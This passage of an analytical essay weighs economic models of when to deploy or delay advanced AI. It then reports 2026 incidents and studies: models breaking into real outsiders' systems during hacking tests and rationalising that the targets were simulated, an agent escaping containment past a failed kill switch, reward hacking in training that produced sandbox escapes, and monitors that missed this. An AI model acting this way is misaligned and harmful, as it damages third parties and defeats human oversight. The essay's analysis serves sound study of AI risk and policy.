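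The failed pause of 2023 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned models that many experts considered harmless. Companies might behave differently if the danger were clear, though Anthropic's retreat from its own promise to stop suggests that competition would still make stopping hard.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a technology brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 2 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case the first use causes a loss of 900. If people deploy it now, the average result is

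0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 900 = 19.6 − 18 = 1.6

They could instead spend the first period on research and deploy the technology in the second, unless the research shows that it is dangerous. They then get only one period of benefits. If the research would detect a real danger with probability *p*, and never raises a false alarm, the average result is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × (1 − *p*) × 900 = 9.8 − 18 × (1 − *p*)

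| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1.6 |
| Wait, with research that detects 90% of dangers | 8.0 |
| Wait, with research that detects 50% | 0.8 |
| Wait, with research that detects nothing, then deploy | −8.2 |
| Never deploy | 0 |

In this example, waiting can be the best choice or the worst, even though everyone agrees about the size of the danger. Waiting is better than deploying immediately only if research would detect the danger more than about 54 per cent of the time. People who wait and learn nothing have lost half the benefits and still face the whole risk, so they would then do better not to deploy at all.

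Wildavsky would object that the example leaves out the option he prefers, a small trial. Suppose only 1 per cent of users get the technology in the first period. If the harm is proportional to use, a dangerous technology causes a loss of 9 instead of 900, and everyone learns to avoid it. The average result is 9.7, better than any in the table. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, the average falls to −8.1.

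A biased program for screening job applicants belongs to the first kind, because a company that tries it in one department can harm only the people who apply there. A virus or an AI that copies itself belongs to the second. The disagreement about timing is therefore mostly about how much people can learn without deploying a system and how much damage a small deployment can do. Both vary from one risk to another. Tests before release don't reliably predict how today's models will behave in use, so the 90 per cent in the table is probably optimistic for misalignment. Testers can measure more directly whether a model gives useful answers about weapons, and that should not be left to a trial on the public.

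### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have modeled this disagreement formally. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back, and the more powerful the technology has become, the more damage it will do there.

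Each year that passes without a disaster gives society reason to think one is less likely. Suppose people initially put the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20 per cent, and expect that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After ten years without one, the chance falls to 13 per cent, and after 20 years to 8 per cent. The best policy is therefore to allow the technology in the least dangerous sectors first, and to speed up adoption only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

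Some invented figures show how slow this can be. Suppose the two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 3, and people discount future income by 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that a disaster would do damage worth twice what the new technology produces in the sector, with an even chance that the sector could not switch back. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the sector should wait about 19 years before adopting the new technology.

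If the new technology improves by 4.8 per cent a year, the wait grows to about 33 years. The wait is longer because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a delay takes away only a small part of a benefit that keeps growing. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if they pay for only part of the harm they cause. When a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

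The result depends on the assumption that some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology after a disaster. If every sector could switch back, the formula would include no reason for caution, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one. The result also depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

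Gans calls this "lab learning" and changes it. In his model, which has two periods, harm shows up only if people use AI, and the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to notice. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 100, while the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. With nothing to learn, AI would be worth using only if the chance of harm was below 10 per cent. If people can stop after discovering harm, the limit rises to about 17 per cent, because a risky first period teaches them what to do in the second. (A wrong sign in the January 2024 draft would make it 21.)

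If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, they should adopt it fully only when the chance of harm is below about 5.5 per cent. Between that and about 12 per cent, partial adoption is still worthwhile because limited use provides information. So a cautious government may want some early adoption even when it is irreversible.

Gans is right that Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on how people learn. He says that the recent calls for caution mostly concern lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which have precedents. His argument suits those harms well, but it doesn't carry over to extinction, because people in his model always survive to use what they have learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a similar limit, since its economy keeps producing after its disaster. People who call for pauses should accept Gans's practical point that a government that delays AI in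 order to learn has to make sure somebody does the research.

### What delay costs

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay about how AI would improve everyone's life (Shin, 2023). That October, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". His firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake.

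Andreessen has a point about the deaths that delay could cause. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 62 million people die each year, and if better AI would save one in a hundred of them, a year's delay would lead to 620,000 deaths. But about eight billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. To show that delay is wrong, Andreessen would also have to show that a year of safety work would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. Slowing the most powerful models also doesn't have to slow the programs that analyze medical scans.

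Delay has other downsides too. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent when a change in the law threatened to make companies more liable for faulty implants. *Radical Optionality* compares demands for early AI rules with the heavy regulation of nuclear power, which arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean electricity.

#### Jones on growth and extinction

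In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year people run it. Jones calls his figures for the risk "completely made up". He later took up the separate question of how much people should spend on lowering the risk.

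Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so a yearly risk of 1 per cent is as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their consumption. They gain 10 per cent, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the loss is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and they should never begin.

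How long people should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. On that assumption, people should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, which Jones thinks is more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk.

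In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they switch AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits, including an imaginary AI that immediately provides unlimited consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Satisfaction has a ceiling only when γ is above 1.

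| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half as many deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, because people who are already comfortable gain little from the extra wealth. Longer lives make much more difference. If AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a risk of more than one in four becomes acceptable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise sums up the result as showing that fast growth outweighs the danger only if satisfaction has almost no ceiling or people expect to live much longer.

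Counting future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's case of unlimited consumption with γ at 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and would accept less risk. His model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for that. After correcting a mistake in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

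#### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised some readers because he had done so much to spread worry about superintelligence. In it, he compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A person who wants to maximise their life expectancy should then accept any risk of immediate death below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

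People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on a forum. The columns show the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Risk today | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
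| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The eight-month wait is easy to check. If the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, another year's work lowers it by two percentage points. But during that year 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, and four out of five of them, or 2 per cent of all people, would have survived the launch. The loss is about as large as the benefit, so there is almost nothing to gain by waiting.

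But 2.5 per cent of the world's population is about 200 million people, while Bostrom's own figure for deaths is 62 million. The figures differ because he gives everybody the same chance of dying each year. Most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. With the real death rate, a 20 per cent risk would justify waiting roughly nine or ten years, even after allowing for people ageing during the wait. Keeping Bostrom's death rate but assuming that superintelligence adds 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360 gives a wait of nearly 11 years.

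The other assumption that matters is whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and says a full answer would have to include other things. In 2003 he counted future generations as well and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young.

Bostrom seems unsure how firmly to state his conclusion. On his website he says it is "clear" that people can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he says only that this is "plausible". The more cautious wording fits the model better. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he is 65, called the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent".

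Bostrom's paper recommends building the dangerous system quickly but then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to make only moderate progress until the system exists, because researchers can't yet study it. Once companies have built it, he expects a burst of progress in the first few months, as researchers probe the system and use it to help with their work. Engineers would learn from a real machine, as LeCun wants, but without using the public as the test.

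The plan depends on being able to study such a machine safely, and on its owners being willing to wait while competitors catch up. Bostrom notes that tests are worth little if the people in charge won't change their plans after a bad result. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret military projects, or let faster chips pile up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends.

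Bostrom notes that fewer people would die during a delay if ordinary medicine or weaker AI produced good treatments for ageing. If such treatments slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, although his case for hurrying depends almost entirely on superintelligence being the only way to get such treatments soon. A company that built a modest AI tool for finding drugs against ageing would save the lives Andreessen worries about and give safety researchers more time.

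## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show?

Bostrom's plan to build a dangerous system and study it before launch assumes that developers can do so without harming anyone else. In 2026, four leading developers and a government institute found that models had attacked strangers' computers during testing. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of each side's predictions.

### Break-ins during testing

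OpenAI's case, the break-in at Hugging Face, became public first. It happened in early July, during an internal cybersecurity test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI began treating the event as a security incident on 5 July, a day after an internal service the agents were using became unstable and stopped. The company later called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

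OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. The tests asked Claude to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

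| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognised the company as real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems | Decided it was still in a simulation and carried on |
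| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January, after it could not abandon its task. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

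Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed the incidents. Carelessness at one company can't fully explain incidents involving so many organisations.

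### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation, and Claude appeared to believe this. Six weeks later, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

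The investigators had restarted the models from various points in the record and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the original evidence, without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models showed both biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

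The reruns also weakened July's most encouraging finding, that the newest model was the only one to stop by itself. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. But when the investigators restarted the newest model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent. This large fall is hard to interpret because, before doing anything harmful, the newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

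Nobody found a single root cause for the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on one possible cause, training exercises that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of these faulty exercises. In simulations, it then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model had behaved far less badly before this training. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce a reckless agent, but not that it caused the real incidents. Companies have a commercial reason to fix such exercises anyway, because a model that has learned to fool tests is less useful to customers who need working software.

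### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

On 20 September, another model escaped containment when an agent working on a training task managed to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

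OpenAI now runs frontier training without internet access, and it continues to have its strongest models attack their own containment so that it can find the gaps first. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The improvement on two and a half hours may be smaller than it sounds, because someone still has to notice the problem and decide that it is serious before giving the order.

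OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes containment the main protection during research. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. In late September it had also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It would like these documents to become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but acknowledges that this will be hard.

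Some of the people doing this work doubt that it is enough. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

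A news report about what employees think doesn't show that they are right, or how many colleagues disagree. Still, these employees have worked with models that LeCun and Pinker have not seen. Anthropic's point about internal models is also consistent with the year's other incidents, since some of the worst behaviour came from models that no customer could use.

### What METR could confirm

On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

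Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

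If limited capability keeps the risk low, that reassurance won't last as the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly acknowledges this. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its list of limitations includes the possibility that they do, or that they will suddenly gain dangerous abilities.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

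Better access brought a new difficulty, because readers have to take much of what METR reported on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

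Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that standards can't develop from opaque judgements of this sort. She writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to pass it during training. So builders can't use a good score to show that a model is safe, and critics who call the danger urgent have no accepted measurement to cite.

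### Ordinary engineering or a warning?

Builders can read the year's incidents as mundane faults that engineers found and fixed. Somebody left a connection open, victims had weak passwords, and instructions didn't specify what was off limits. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, called OpenAI's incident mostly a containment story and argued that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. The remedies were also familiar, and companies now check that a sandbox is sealed, state the limits of an exercise and watch it in real time. According to Anthropic, the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. All this fits Huang's position that a lab should not ship a model it can't control.

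But people can learn from a failure only once they notice it. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. OpenAI's September escape happened after a month of hardening.

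The repairs also relied on risk work, so it is misleading to call them just ordinary engineering. To find out why Claude had attacked real companies, Anthropic used interpretability and reruns designed to expose misalignment. Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that exist because people worry about losing control of AI, wrote independent reports on the Hugging Face break-in. McKerchar's fundamentals would have closed the open connection, but would not have revealed that the model was generating excuses to continue.

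Critics of the builders can say that the fixes came only after the faults had caused harm, and that the harm fell on outsiders rather than early adopters who had accepted some risk in return for a better tool. The models also hadn't passed any of the visible checkpoints, such as an economy run by robots, that Richards and colleagues expect to give people time to reconsider.

This reading has problems too. The damage was small, and the models attacked because people had told them to attack something. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done. A model that breaks into the wrong company to solve a puzzle shows how a badly specified task can lead to harm, which is an early step in the usual account of misalignment. It doesn't show that the model would resist its makers or seek power.

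Most of these break-ins happened during work on AI risk, which is even more awkward for the critics. Companies and governments run hacking tests largely because they worry about dangerous capabilities. Yet a government safety institute left internet access switched on, and despite years of warnings about extinction, nobody had checked the setting. Anthropic, which talks about catastrophe more than most companies, spent the spring strengthening its defences but admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

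Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility that the disclosure was marketing, and quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic also published a second report saying that its own tests had missed the fault, which a company trying to show off its product would have little reason to do.

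### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also publish information about a new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

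The European Union can do more to a company that breaks its rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with New York's $1 million.

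These laws fit the incidents of 2026 poorly. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes a few hundred database rows would not ordinarily count. The European Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, as some staff have discussed, rules that apply on release will not cover the models that most worry the people who work with them.

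In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed filling part of this gap (Lehane, 2026). He wants developers to notify an organisation promptly when a model gets past its security during development or testing. He also called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI now supports some Californian bills it had declined to endorse, and he attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

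*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The liability provision closely matches the year's incidents and would give developers a financial reason to check the network settings, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

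None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

### What the precautions have cost

Published figures for the cost of complying with these laws are hard to find. As a rough illustration, a developer that hired 20 compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company New York's law covers, and 0.02 per cent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The real cost could be several times higher once annual audits begin in Illinois.

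For the largest companies, much of the work of complying may be documenting what they already do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a guide to how its practices matched Californian and European requirements. It said its existing safety framework included measures beyond what the law required. A smaller developer without such a framework would have more to do. Lehane wants frontier rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded labs.

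The delays that companies have documented came from their own decisions. On 28 September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. So customers waited for a more capable tool because of safety concerns, but they were waiting for an agent less likely to do things they hadn't authorised. The wait wasn't long, since Epoch AI was comparing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model by mid-November.

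Anthropic's spring security drive is better evidence for the tools version of the distraction claim. In April the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer. If the engineers were away for two to three months, the company gave up 25 to 38 engineer-years of product work. The reassigned group was 40 per cent as large as the total safety staff Olson counted at four companies.

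Builders complain about this kind of trade-off, in which engineers leave product work and users get fewer new features. But Anthropic's security team ordered it because well-resourced attackers had reason to steal the company's new model, and because the company's staff were adopting autonomous agents faster than it could adjust its defences. A company whose managers thought extinction from AI was impossible would have had the same reasons to do it.
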